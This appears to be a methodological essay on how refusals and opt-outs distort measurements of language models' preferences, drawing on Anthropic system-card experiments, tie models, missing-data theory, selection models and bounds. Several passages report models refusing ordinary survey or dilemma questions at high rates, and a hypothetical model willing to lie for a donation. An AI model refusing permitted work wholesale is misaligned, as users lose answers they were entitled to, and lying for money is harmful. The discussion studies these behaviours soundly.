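Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's pre-release tests, describes an experiment that used opt-outs to find which tasks the model would rather avoid. The researchers gave Claude pairs of tasks that varied in difficulty, topic, type and expected impact, and told it to complete whichever task it preferred. Some of the tasks were opt-outs, such as "Do nothing" and "Discontinue this interaction", and others let Claude choose what to write.

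The researchers ran 75 rounds of comparisons and computed Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. In the standard version, a task with rating E(A) should beat one with rating E(B) with probability

1 / (1 + 10^([E(B) − E(A)]/400))

After each comparison, Elo raises the winner's rating and lowers the loser's in proportion to how surprising the result was. Elo's win-probability curve is the Bradley-Terry formula in different units, with 1 unit of logit utility equal to about 174 Elo points. The main practical difference is that Elo updates the ratings one result at a time, so they can depend somewhat on the order of the comparisons.

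Anthropic set the mean rating of the opt-out tasks to zero. Ratings fell below zero for 87.2% of the harmful tasks and 7.9% of the tasks with a positive impact. Claude also preferred free-choice tasks to prescribed ones and, less strongly, preferred easy tasks. The researchers concluded that Claude would generally rather do nothing or end the interaction than carry out a harmful task. They were not confident that such results are meaningful evidence about Claude's welfare, partly because training affects the behaviors they measured.

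Without the opt-outs, the ratings would have shown only that harmful tasks rank below helpful ones. But the experiment offered the opt-out as one of the two options in some pairs rather than as a third option in every pair, so Claude could be given two harmful tasks with no listed way to decline both. Anthropic doesn't explain how it scored a pair if Claude did neither task. Using the ratings to predict how often Claude would refuse both tasks also requires assuming independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the prediction combines results from separate two-way comparisons.

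The independent study of twelve tasks, whose "Do nothing" baseline follows Anthropic's, fitted a Bradley-Terry model instead of Elo. It took ten tasks from the Claude Opus 4 card, added one opt-out and one free-choice task, and presented the pairs to GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 in five wordings. Both models gave each task a rating of the same sign, in free text and in a format that required a choice, although the ratings often differed substantially in size. This supports the zero point, but the ten tasks were five of Claude Opus 4's favorites and five of its least favorites. Tasks that a model finds only slightly worthwhile would be a harder test.

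The zero point was less stable when the same study tested sequences of two tasks. Haiku rated many single tasks above the opt-out, but rated sequences of those tasks below it. If doing nothing is worth zero and each task is worth more than zero, two tasks in a row should also be worth more than zero. Possible explanations are that Haiku dislikes longer assignments, or that the value of the opt-out changes when the alternative is longer. In either case, a zero point estimated with single tasks may not apply to other kinds of question.

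Anthropic's later practice has varied. *Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5* again used opting out as the baseline. The *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 reports only a light welfare check, which scored 1,160 simulated conversations for traits such as expressed emotion and included no task choices.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a much larger tournament of 3,600 tasks. The researchers modelled 3,170 tasks on real use, and the other 430 covered unusual subjects, including harmful requests. They computed Elo ratings over 50 Swiss rounds, which pair tasks with similar records. Harmful tasks again came last, but the researchers describe no opt-out baseline. The ratings therefore rank the tasks without showing the point below which the model would rather do nothing. Swiss rounds also tend to match low-rated tasks with each other, which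 produces many of the pairs that a model is most likely to refuse.

To test whether the consequences of leaving a task undone affected the ranking, one version of the prompt stated that other agents would complete the leftover tasks. The rankings from this and most other versions correlated at 0.73 to 0.89. The order was therefore fairly stable, but this doesn't show whether an opt-out would keep its place in the ranking.

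Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 repeats the tournament and adds a more controlled experiment. The researchers rewrote 50 tasks to change one property at a time, such as harm or difficulty, and measured how often each version beat a fixed set of reference tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 was more averse to difficult tasks than the earlier models. The fixed reference tasks make the win rates comparable, but choosing a reference task isn't the same as opting out. A low win rate could mean that Claude would rather do nothing than write a hard proof, or only that it would rather do something easier.

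### Ending a conversation

Most opt-outs in these experiments are hypothetical or last for one question. Anthropic also tested one with an actual effect by letting Claude Opus 4 end a conversation at any time. Another Claude model played 850 simulated users in 18 categories, and the researchers calculated how often Claude Opus 4 ended the conversation before turn 7. It did so most often when the conversation involved requests for harmful content, privacy violations or sexual content, and least often when it involved coding, legal advice or explanations of concepts.

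These results fit the task ratings well, and they come from choices Claude made during the interaction. But each conversation offers the opt-out repeatedly, so the percentages don't measure how often Claude leaves when offered the choice once. If Claude had a 10% chance of leaving at each of six turns, it would end 47% of the conversations, and with a 5% chance it would end 26%. To estimate the utility of leaving, a researcher would need to fit the formula turn by turn, because the user's behavior changes the conversation Claude would be leaving.

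Leaving also doesn't always express dislike. When two copies of Claude talked freely and could stop at any time, they stopped after about seven turns on average, usually because the conversation had reached a natural end. The researchers took their cutoff from this average, and it should remove many ordinary goodbyes.

In August 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 a version of this ability in its chat apps, for use as a last resort with persistently harmful or abusive users. Records of its use would be harder to interpret as preferences than the simulated conversations, because a model that keeps talking may be following that restriction.

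Models that leave bad conversations don't necessarily place a high value on being able to leave. In the tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked five models to choose between changes to their own situation and small improvements in their helpfulness, such as saving a user several hours. On average, the models chose the ability to end interactions 23% of the time, the lowest rate for any change. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 also ranked this ability low for itself, but chose it considerably more often when another copy of the model would benefit.

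The logit model offers one explanation. The expected gain from adding an option to end a conversation is

ln[1 + exp(V(end) − V(continue))]

The gain is 0.02 if continuing is better by 4 units, as it might be in an ordinary coding session, and 2.1 if ending is better by 2 units. An opt-out that is valuable in a few abusive conversations can therefore have little value on average.

### "No preference" is different from "neither"

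Some answers decline to choose for another reason, namely that the two options seem equally good. Statisticians have separate models for these answers, which they call ties. Rao and Kupper (1967), in *Ties in Paired-Comparison Experiments*, assumed that a judge notices a difference only when it exceeds a threshold η. In logit form,

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[V(A) − V(B) − η]))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[V(B) − V(A) − η]))

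and a tie has the remaining probability. Davidson (1970), in *On Extending the Bradley-Terry Model to Accommodate Ties in Paired Comparison Experiments*, instead gave ties a term of their own:

P(tie) = ν·exp(m) / [exp(V(A)) + exp(V(B)) + ν·exp(m)], where m = [V(A) + V(B)]/2

The parameter ν controls how common ties are. Davidson's formula has the same form as a multinomial logit in which the third option's utility changes with the average utility of A and B. But the utility of an opt-out stays the same when A and B get worse. The table compares the two models, with the opt-out's utility set to 0 and ν set to 1.

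| Utilities of A and B | Chance of "neither" | Chance of a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 6% | 33% |
| 2 and −1 | 11% | 18% |
| −1 and −4 | 72% | 18% |
| −2 and −2 | 79% | 33% |

A tie is most likely when the options are close in value, while an opt-out is most likely when both are bad. A researcher who fits a tie model to refusals would therefore conclude that an AI that refuses every pair of harmful tasks is indifferent among them. Answers such as "equal" belong in a tie model, and an experiment can offer both "equal" and "neither" so that the AI doesn't have to use the same answer for indifference and refusal.

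Dropping ties is safe under Davidson's model but not under Rao and Kupper's. In Davidson's model, the odds between A and B stay the same, so a gap of 1 still gives A 73% of the remaining answers. In Rao and Kupper's model with η at 0.69, the same gap gives A 79%, which would make preferences look stronger than they are, because the threshold removes proportionally more of the answers that would have gone to the weaker option.

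*Who Gets the Kidney?* tested a third answer that works more like a tie. Nine language models could give a kidney to either of two patients or flip a coin, in 14 scenarios from an earlier study of people. The patients differed in age, alcohol use and number of dependents. People flipped the coin often and at a fairly similar rate across the scenarios, while most models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped it more often than the other models, but still much less often than people. Changing the wording of the third option made little difference to most models.

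Dickerson and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards decisive answers. A coin flip is an unusual opt-out, though, because one of the patients still gets the kidney. Its expected utility is the average of the two outcomes, so a chooser who cares only about outcomes and has even a slight preference should never flip. People may flip because they think it is fair or because they don't want to be responsible for the decision. The models also answered very consistently when they had to pick a patient. Between 0.2% and 6.2% of their choices went against the majority, with Claude 3.5 Haiku the highest. A tie model would predict few coin flips from choices this consistent, and the most from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

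The researchers then trained four open-source models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. None of the four had used the coin flip before training, and afterwards all of them used it fairly often. But more than 60% of their flips came when the person had chosen a patient, and they missed over 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. Training seems to have raised the utility of flipping in general more than it taught the models which cases people find hard. People's flips may also be difficult to predict from the patients' attributes alone. The best of the four matched 66% of all decisions, about the same as a small neural network that the researchers fitted directly to the data.

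## View three: treat refusals as missing answers with a cause

On View three, one process determines whether a model answers, and another determines what it picks. A refusal hides a choice the model would otherwise have made, so the readable replies are a selected sample. Pollsters have the same problem when people who hang up would have voted differently from people who stay on the line.

### Three kinds of missing answer

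The statistician Donald Rubin sorted missing data by cause in 1976, and his categories are still standard. Data are missing completely at random when the gaps are unrelated to anything in the study, for example when a software fault loses one reply in five. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) created such gaps in a survey on disaster preparedness by deleting 20% of the answers at random, to set an easy baseline for harder tests.

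Data are confusingly called "missing at random" when the gaps depend only on things the researcher has recorded. For example, a model might refuse more often in Arabic than in English, but equally often within each language regardless of which option it would have picked. Data are missing not at random when the gaps depend on the missing answers themselves, even after the researcher accounts for everything recorded. This is informative missingness, and it is the hardest kind to correct because the researcher would need the missing answers to detect it.

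Refusals by language models are often uneven. *Clash of Languages* (2026) asked models to write passages for, against or neutral on 14 political topics, and confirmed 790 refusals by hand. Every model with more than one refusal refused more often when asked to argue against the proposal than when asked to argue for it. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), where models played women answering a survey about abortion, Llama 3.1 8B refused most often when the woman was young, less educated, more religious and non-white. The researchers dropped 17 personas that it refused to play on all three attempts. They knew each persona's traits, so they could in principle have corrected for much of this imbalance by weighting. A researcher who asks whether a model would lie for $1,000 has no comparable record from which to estimate the missing answers.

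### How selective refusals move the exchange rate

Suppose a model would accept an offer with probability p. Let q₁ be the chance that it answers when it would accept, and q₀ the chance that it answers when it would say "no". Readable acceptances then make up q₁·p of all runs, and readable "no" answers make up q₀·(1 − p). The odds of acceptance among the readable replies are

q₁·p / [q₀·(1 − p)]

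and taking logarithms gives

ln[p/(1 − p)] + ln(q₁/q₀)

In the logit model, the first term is a + b·log₁₀ x, so dropping the refusals adds ln(q₁/q₀) to the intercept a and does not change the slope b.

Epidemiologists rely on this result in case-control studies, which deliberately recruit a larger share of the sick than of the healthy. *Regression for partially observed variables and nonparametric quantiles of conditional probabilities* (2007) derives it from separate sampling probabilities for the two outcomes. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) adds that only the logistic curve has this property, so in a Thurstone or probit model the selection would also distort the shape of the curve. Epidemiologists can usually accept a wrong intercept because they mostly want the slope, which measures how strongly an exposure is associated with a disease. But the exchange rate is 10^(−a/b),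 so a wrong intercept makes it wrong too.

For example, suppose Model T refuses 60% of the time when it would have said "no", and never when it would have accepted. Then q₁ is 1, q₀ is 0.4 and the shift is ln(2.5), or 0.92. The intercept rises from −6 to −5.08 while the slope stays at 2, so the estimated exchange rate falls from $1,000 to about $350.

| Donation | Would accept | Expected "yes" in 20 | Expected "no" in 20 | Expected refusals in 20 | Acceptances among readable replies |
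|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 2% | 0.4 | 7.9 | 11.8 | 4% |
| $100 | 12% | 2.4 | 7.0 | 10.6 | 25% |
| $1,000 | 50% | 10 | 4 | 6 | 71% |
| $10,000 | 88% | 17.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 95% |
| $100,000 | 98% | 19.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 99% |

The percentages in the last column lie exactly on a logistic curve, so the fit looks as good as it did without refusals. No test of fit on the readable replies can detect the problem.

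If Model T instead refused 60% of the time when it would have accepted, the estimate would rise to about $2,900. The error also depends on the slope, because the formula divides the shift by b. For a model with the same exchange rate of $1,000 but a slope of 0.5, the refusals in the table would lower the estimate to about $15. The same pattern of refusals therefore causes the largest errors for models that respond only weakly to the size of the donation.

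Refusals distort utility estimates in the same way. If a model would pick A over B on 15 of 20 runs, the utility gap is 1.1. If it refuses on three of the five runs in which it would have picked B, the readable replies split 15 to 2 and the gap becomes 2.0.

The fitted slope is correct only if q₁/q₀ is the same at every amount. Suppose a model that would accept becomes less likely to say so as the donation grows, so that ln(q₁/q₀) falls by 1 with each tenfold increase. The fitted slope would then be 1 instead of 2, and the model would seem less sensitive to money than it is. The logit formula must also describe the choices correctly. *Local case-control sampling* (2013) gives an example in which the fitted formula leaves out an interaction with family history. In the full population, eating oatmeal multiplies the odds of the outcome by about 4, but in a sample selected by outcome it appears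 to multiply them by 0.44.

### Asking again, leaving out and filling in

Many AI researchers respond to a refusal by asking again. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave models 640 dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes and asked whom the car should save. If a model refused or didn't follow the answer format, they repeated the question, for up to 10 attempts in all. Most models needed fewer than two attempts per dilemma on average.

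Retrying is statistically the same as deleting the refusals, although it seems to recover the missing answers. The researcher keeps the first readable answer each time, so the answers come from the same selected distribution. To collect 20 readable replies from Model T at $1,000, a researcher would need about 29 attempts and would record about 14 acceptances. The estimated exchange rate would still be $350, which is wrong, but the smaller margin of error would make it look more reliable.

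Retrying is more reasonable for formatting errors, and Samway and colleagues say that many of the apparent refusals they saw were formatting errors. They published the cumulative response rate after each attempt, so readers can see which models needed more attempts. Even with an average of just under two attempts, almost half of all attempts could have failed.

Other researchers have left out whole models. In *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024) gave models 6,500 dilemmas in ten languages. The dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. Meta's three Llama 2 models answered none of them, giving replies such as "I cannot make decisions that result in harm or death". The researchers excluded all three, along with two Falcon models that ignored the answer format. They also grouped the dilemmas into sessions of 13 and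 repeated a whole session if any prompt in it failed. A model that refused 5% of dilemmas independently would finish only about half of its sessions at the first attempt.

Llama 2 gave no choices to analyze, so leaving it out was hard to avoid. But the exclusion changes what a comparison across models means, because the models most likely to refuse to rank lives are missing. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem in its study of candidates' popularity, where the models that provided percentages may be a non-random subset more likely to make confident forecasts.

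Exclusion is still common. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) left out four models that refused more than 25% of the questions in a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest refusal rate, at 83.6%. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) kept all ten of its models and instead removed eight questions that at least one model never answered. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but most of the removed questions were about controversial topics or specific institutions. Removing them lowered Claude Opus 4.7's refusal rate from 20.8% to 11.8%, so the reduced set understates how often it refuses.

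Researchers sometimes fill in the missing answers instead. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, excludes refusals from its main analysis, then checks the results by replacing each refusal with the most common answer to that question. This check is useful when answers are missing at random, but it would not detect the bias in Model T. At $1,000, the most common readable answer is "yes", so the six refusals become acceptances and the acceptance rate rises to 80%. At $100, the most common answer is "no", and the rate is 12%. Both analyses would therefore wrongly put the crossing point well below $1,000.

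Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, tested another replacement, the midpoint of the scale. Six AI systems discussed political topics with simulated users, and two of the six, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored all the positions from 0 to 10. Timoneda also counted a reply as a refusal if it set out both sides without endorsing either. The study mainly measured how far an answer moved towards the user's own side for each step in the user's politics. Using the midpoint isn't neutral, because it can lower or raise this figure. On abortion, DeepSeek's answers moved by 1.53 points per step when Timoneda left refusals out, and by 0.36 when each refusal counted as a 5. On climate change, the midpoint raised the figure for Google's Gemma from 0.20 to 0.69. Gemma refused mostly when the user was a climate skeptic, so the added 5s pulled down the average at that end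 of the scale.

### What the refusal counts can reveal

Counting the refusals at each amount is clearly better than discarding them. At $10, Model T would say "no" on almost every run, so 12 refusals in 20 suggest that it answers only 40% of the time when it would say "no". At $100,000, it would nearly always accept, and it almost never refuses to answer. If q₁ and q₀ don't change with the amount, the researcher can estimate both from the ends of the table, correct for the shift and recover the $1,000.

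Another explanation fits the same counts perfectly. Suppose the true exchange rate is $350 and the model refuses to answer more often when the offer is small, whichever answer it would have given. If it refuses 59% of the time at $10, 53% at $100, 30% at $1,000, 7% at $10,000 and 1% at $100,000, every expected count in the table is unchanged. In that case the refusals are missing at random once the researcher accounts for the amount, and dropping them is correct. More runs at the same amounts would make the counts more precise but would not help the researcher choose between $350 and $1,000.

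The refusal counts also need checking. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) identified refusals by their wording, then checked 67 of the matches by reading them. Four were substantive answers with a refusing phrase partway through. The error rate is small, but misclassified answers would matter more at $100,000, where Model T hardly ever refuses, than at $10.

### Selection models

Economists often handle this problem with a selection model, which James Heckman developed in the 1970s. A standard use is the study of wages, which economists can observe only for people who have jobs. Applied to the lie question, the model has two equations:

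answer if c + d·z + u > 0

accept if a + b·log₁₀ x + e > 0

Here u and e are normally distributed noise with correlation ρ, and z is a variable that affects whether the model answers. If ρ is zero, dropping the refusals does not bias the estimates. If ρ is positive, runs that are more likely to produce an answer are also more likely to produce an acceptance, as with Model T. The researcher estimates ρ and both equations together.

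The correction depends mainly on the variable z, which must affect whether the model answers without affecting what it chooses. Suppose one version of the prompt makes Model T answer 40% of the time when it would say "no", and a more reassuring version raises this to 80%. At $1,000, acceptances would make up 71% of readable replies under the first version and 56% under the second. If the reassurance didn't change the model's preferences, the fall must come from "no" answers that used to be missing, and the trend is towards the true figure of 50%. Without such a variable, the estimate of ρ depends almost entirely on the assumption that the noise is normal, which is a weak basis for a correction.

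AI researchers have an advantage over survey researchers because they can easily repeat prompts and assign them at random. But they need to find a prompt that changes only the model's willingness to answer. In *Progressive in Principle*, Gemini refused 98% of questions about Swiss referendums when the prompt was brief and in German, but only 13% when it included the full context. Context strongly affects whether the model answers, but it also gives the model information that could change its vote. Changing the language could also change the vote. *Clash of Languages* found that the language of the prompt was the main systematic influence on the positions its models took, even after the researchers removed the refused cases. Telling the model that it may decline, or changing the reply format, seems more promising, but a researcher would still have to show that this doesn't affect the model's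 choices.

The correction can be large in human surveys. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) estimated a correlation of about 0.47 between whether people answered a life satisfaction question in a US election survey and what their answer was. The corrected results contained many more people who were only slightly satisfied or not satisfied at all. The study presents this as an illustration of how sensitive the results are to nonresponse rather than as a final estimate. A first selection model of an AI's preferences should probably be presented the same way.

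### Weighting

Inverse-probability weighting is simpler. The researcher estimates how likely each kind of prompt is to get an answer, then weights each readable reply by the inverse of that probability. Suppose a model would accept 80% of offers in English and 20% in Arabic, but it answers every English prompt and only a quarter of the Arabic ones. With 100 prompts in each language, the readable replies contain 85 acceptances out of 125, or 68%. Counting each Arabic answer four times gives 100 out of 200, or 50%, the correct average.

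The method assumes that refusals are missing at random within each group. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes a similar warning that weighting election polls works only if respondents resemble non-respondents in the same weighting category. For Model T, the natural groups are the donation amounts. At $1,000, a "yes" and a "no" would get the same weight, so acceptances would remain at 71% and the estimate at $350. To get back to $1,000, the researcher would have to give each "no" 2.5 times the weight of a "yes", which requires already knowing q₀ and q₁.

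Weighting also fails when a model refuses every time, because there are no readable replies to represent the missing ones. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, never answered five of the items that Wightman and colleagues asked 20 times each. Weighting is also unreliable when a model almost always refuses. If it answers 2% of the time, each answer needs a weight of 50, so a few unusual replies can decide the result. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* limited all weights to at most 10.

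### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski proposed working out what researchers can conclude from the data without assuming anything about the missing answers. For each donation, counting every refusal as a "no" gives the lowest possible acceptance rate, and counting every refusal as a "yes" gives the highest.

| Donation | Lowest possible acceptance rate | Highest possible acceptance rate |
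|---|---|---|
| $10 | 2% | 61% |
| $100 | 12% | 65% |
| $1,000 | 50% | 80% |
| $10,000 | 88% | 95% |
| $100,000 | 98% | 99% |

The lowest rate reaches one half at $1,000, so the exchange rate can't be higher than that. The highest rate is above one half at every amount, so the exchange rate could be $350, $10 or a few cents. We therefore know only that Model T would lie for $1,000 or less. This is correct but not very informative, and the true exchange rate happens to be at the very top of the range. If Model T refused on only 10% of the runs in which it would have said "no", the bounds would narrow to between about $770 and $1,000. Reducing refusals therefore helps more than any correction afterwards.

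An intermediate approach assumes a limit on how much the missing answers differ from the observed ones. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* describes how Jeff Dominitz and Manski did this for election polls, by setting bounds on the difference between respondents' and non-respondents' preferences. Suppose a researcher assumes that the acceptance rate behind Model T's refusals differs from its readable rate by at most 20 percentage points. At $1,000, the overall rate would then lie between 65% and 77%. The true rate of 50% falls outside this range because the acceptance rate behind the refusals is zero, 71 points below the readable rate. The range is only as credible as the assumed limit, and researchers have little evidence yet on what limits are sensible for language models.

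Timoneda compared worst-case bounds with tighter bounds that the economist David Lee introduced in 2009. Lee's method assumes that changing the user from liberal to conservative can only add answers, or can only remove them. For instance, Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of replies to strongly conservative users and 5% of replies to strongly liberal ones. If the change only adds answers, the model would not have given about 86% of its answers to conservatives if the users had been liberal. Timoneda removed that share of the conservative group's scores, once from the top and once from the bottom, and compared the remaining scores with the liberal group's each time.

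| System, on abortion | Worst-case bounds | Lee bounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.5 to 4.9 | 3.5 to 3.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −6.3 to 9.5 | 7.8 to 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −8.0 to 8.1 | −0.4 to 4.6 |

The figures show how much higher a system scored on a scale from 0 (abortion always illegal) to 10 (always legal) when it spoke to a strongly liberal user instead of a strongly conservative one. GPT-5.5 rarely refused and clearly adapted to the user under either method. For DeepSeek, the conclusion depends on Lee's assumption, which could fail if changing the user turns some refusals into answers and some answers into refusals. Neither method settles whether Claude's stated position changed. It is more certain that Claude was much more willing to state a position to a conservative user than to a liberal one.

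The same method could help with exchange rates. If a larger donation can only make a model more willing to answer, a researcher could compare acceptance at $100 and $10,000 among the runs that would produce an answer at both amounts. But the result would apply only to those runs, which could have a different exchange rate from the runs in which the model refuses.

### Protest answers and people who always say no

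Environmental economists have dealt with a problem similar to refusals for decades. In contingent valuation, they ask people what they would pay for something without a market price, such as a clean river. Some people answer "nothing" because the river is worth nothing to them. Others answer "nothing" because they think the polluter should pay or dislike putting a price on nature. Economists call this second group's answers protest answers. Analysts who delete them assume that protesters value the river about as much as everyone else does, while analysts who enter them as zeros assume that protesters don't value it at all.

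Bengt Kriström's spike model of 1997 allows a share of people to have a willingness to pay of exactly zero, with a smooth curve for the rest. Hurdle models add a separate step in which a person first decides whether to consider paying at all. A simple version for the lie question is

P(accept x) = h·F(x)

where h is the chance that the model is open to a trade and F is the ordinary logistic curve. If h is 0.6 and F is Model T's curve, the exchange rate is $1,000 on the runs that clear the hurdle. Acceptances reach half of all runs only at about $6,400, and if h is below 0.5 they never do. A researcher therefore has to say which figure the exchange rate refers to.

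Von Haefen, Massey and Adamowicz (2005) and Burton and Rigby (2009) applied models of this kind to serial non-participation, in which a respondent chooses the status quo in every question. Burton and Rigby also used latent-class models, which sort respondents into hidden groups with different rules and estimate the size of each group.

A heritage survey shows how much the treatment of such people can matter. Ardeshiri, Etminani-Ghasrodashti and colleagues (2019), in *Conservation or deterioration in heritage sites?*, asked 489 residents of Shiraz, in Iran, to vote on six proposals each. Every proposal was for an annual levy of 100,000 to 2.5 million rials to preserve a garden, religious site or historical site. The researchers fitted a latent-class logit with five groups, setting the utility of paying to minus infinity for "nay-sayers", who rejected every levy, and to plus infinity for "yea-sayers",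 who accepted every one. They estimated that 13.9% of the sample were nay-sayers and 22.7% were yea-sayers.

Average willingness to pay for historical sites was about 1.17 million rials a year. Ardeshiri and colleagues argue that leaving out the extreme groups would bias this figure, and the size of the change can be calculated from their published group averages. Leaving out only the nay-sayers would raise the average by 16%, to about 1.36 million. Leaving out both the nay-sayers and the yea-sayers would lower it to about 950,000, which is 19% below the original.

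The original figure is also weak because Ardeshiri and colleagues assigned yea-sayers the largest levy in the survey, 2.5 million rials, although these people might pay more. About 80% of the estimated average for religious sites comes from this assumption, so a survey with a higher top levy could have produced a much higher value. The researchers also caution that nay-sayers may value the sites and object only to the levy, and they recommend asking about motives. An AI model's rejection of every donation could likewise reflect either concern for honesty or an objection to the idea of selling it.

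Applying these methods to AI models takes some care. Ardeshiri and colleagues could recognize a nay-sayer because the same person rejected several levies. Twenty separate runs of a prompt are more like 20 people who each answer once, so a researcher can't tell from a single "no" which group a run belongs to. The researcher could ask about several donations in one conversation, although the answers might then influence each other, as in dual response. Alternatively, the researcher could group prompt wordings instead of runs, separating those that lead the model to refuse from those that lead it to trade.

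No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have fitted refusals and choices together in a selection or hurdle model of a language model's preferences. Timoneda comes closest, analyzing refusal as an outcome alongside stance and bounding the effect of one on the other. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences together with the precision of a model's choices and the chance of a random lapse, but its choice rule has no separate term for refusals.

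### Is there a missing answer?

View three assumes that a model that refuses would have made a particular choice if it had answered. This assumption is fairly natural for people, since they can have a preference and keep it to themselves. Whether it makes sense for a language model depends on how the model produces its reply.

If the reply is a single token, the refusal can't be informative in the way the Model T example requires. Buchanan and Foster showed that sampling is equivalent to adding independent Gumbel noise to each token's score and choosing the token with the highest total. We can therefore compare the totals for "yes" and "no" first, then compare the larger one with the total for the token that begins a refusal. With Gumbel noise, the size of the larger total is independent of which option it belongs to. Refusal is therefore equally likely after a "yes" and after a "no" (q₁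 = q₀), so dropping the refusals doesn't change the exchange rate.

Selective refusal can arise when a model reasons before it answers. If the model starts by discussing honesty, it may be more likely to answer "no" or refuse, while if it starts by discussing the charity, it may be more likely to answer "yes". Pooling answers to different wordings can have the same effect if the wordings that discourage lying also encourage refusal. A researcher who treats refusals as random because the software draws words at random would miss both possibilities.

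The argument from random sampling is stronger when the outcome lies outside the model. *RAW* (2026) uses it to study whether refusals drive users away, by comparing users whose prompts a model happened to refuse with users whose nearly identical prompts it happened to answer. The method requires that no unrecorded factor affects both the refusal and the user's return, and that every kind of prompt has some chance of being refused and some chance of being answered. Randomness in sampling has no direct link to a user's patience, but it can influence both whether a model refuses and which option it would have picked had it answered.

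With an open-weight model, a researcher could test for this directly by stopping a run just before the refusal, blocking the words that begin it, and letting the model continue to a choice. If these runs ended in "no" much more often than runs where the model answered freely, the refusals would be informative, provided an answer obtained this way counts as the missing one.

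## View four: treat never trading as a finite rate beyond the tested range

According to view four, a model would make any trade if the donation were large enough. If Model N turned down every donation up to $100,000, the test stopped too soon, and its exchange rate is some amount above $100,000. Medical statisticians do the same when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They record that each survivor lived at least as long as the trial lasted and use that when estimating typical survival, rather than dropping the survivors or assuming they will live forever.

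The view is plausible for many goods that people call priceless. Few people would name a sum for their own life, but most accept a small risk of death when they drive to work. A model that won't lie for a $100,000 donation might still lie for $10 billion. A researcher can doubt the exact figure and still accept that $100,000 is an arbitrary place to stop testing.

### The likelihood of a switch that never comes

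Suppose a researcher asks the lie question in several wordings and notes where the answers to each wording switch from mostly "no" to mostly "yes". Because the offers come in steps, the researcher learns only that the switch lies between two neighbouring amounts. Let F(x) be the proportion of wordings that have switched by amount x. A wording that switches between a lower amount l and an upper amount u contributes

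F(u) − F(l)

to the likelihood, which is the probability of the data under a given curve. A wording that never switches contributes

1 − F(c)

where c is the largest amount in the test. As in the earlier fits, the software picks the curve that maximises the product of these terms.

Interval regression gives the curve a fixed shape, usually a normal distribution of the logarithm of the amount:

F(x) = Φ( [log₁₀ x − μ] / σ )

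Here 10^μ is the median exchange rate and σ measures how much the wordings differ. The related Tobit model, which James Tobin introduced in 1958, applies when values are known exactly up to a limit. A researcher could use it after making further offers to find the exact rate at which each wording switches. If y is the logarithm of that rate, the wording contributes the height of the normal curve, φ([y − μ]/σ)/σ, to the likelihood. A wording that never switches still contributes 1 − F(c).

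Both methods need some wordings to switch. If none do, the likelihood keeps rising as μ grows, and the separation problem returns. The wordings that switch determine the shape of the curve, and the methods assume the others follow the same curve further out.

### Ten wordings of the lie question

The Turnbull estimate, named after the statistician Bruce Turnbull, makes no assumption about the shape of the curve. Imagine that a researcher tries ten wordings with donations from $10 to $100,000. Four switch between $100 and $1,000, two switch between $1,000 and $10,000, and four never switch. The likelihood is

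[F(1,000) − F(100)]⁴ × [F(10,000) − F(1,000)]² × [1 − F(100,000)]⁴

and it is largest when the three terms equal the observed proportions of 40%, 20% and 40%. So 40% of the wordings have switched by $1,000 and 60% by $10,000, which puts the median between those two amounts. If the researcher drops the four wordings that never switch, four of the remaining six have switched by $1,000, and the median falls to between $100 and $1,000.

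Interval regression gives a third answer. A normal curve with 40% of the wordings above $100,000 must also have some just below it. The best fit therefore has about 22% of them between $10,000 and $100,000, which raises the median, even though none of the ten switched in that range.

| Treatment of the four wordings that never switch | Median exchange rate |
|---|---|
| Dropped | $100 to $1,000 |
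| Kept as lower bounds, no assumed shape (Turnbull) | $1,000 to $10,000 |
| Kept as lower bounds, normal curve for the logarithm | about $15,000 |

The Turnbull median depends only on how many wordings switch by each amount. It would be the same whether the four wordings that never switched would have done so at $200,000, at $10 billion or at no amount. If six of the ten never switched, though, the researcher could say only that the median is above $100,000.

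The method also works when each donation amount is tested on a separate group of runs, even though chance can then make the acceptance rate fall as the donation rises. If 12 of 20 runs accept $1,000 but only 10 of 20 accept $10,000, the Turnbull estimate pools the two groups and assigns both amounts an acceptance rate of 22 out of 40, or 55%.

### Why a mean needs an upper limit

A mean uses the size of every value, so it can't be calculated when four of the ten values have no upper limit. The usual workaround is to enter the top amount tested for the four wordings where the model never switches. If the other wordings are each counted at the bottom of their intervals, the mean is $40,240, and over 99% of it comes from those four. If the researcher had stopped at $10,000 and entered that instead, the mean would be $4,240. The model's answers are the same in both cases, so the difference comes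 entirely from the researcher's list of donations. Ardeshiri and colleagues faced the same problem with the people who accepted every levy in the Shiraz heritage survey.

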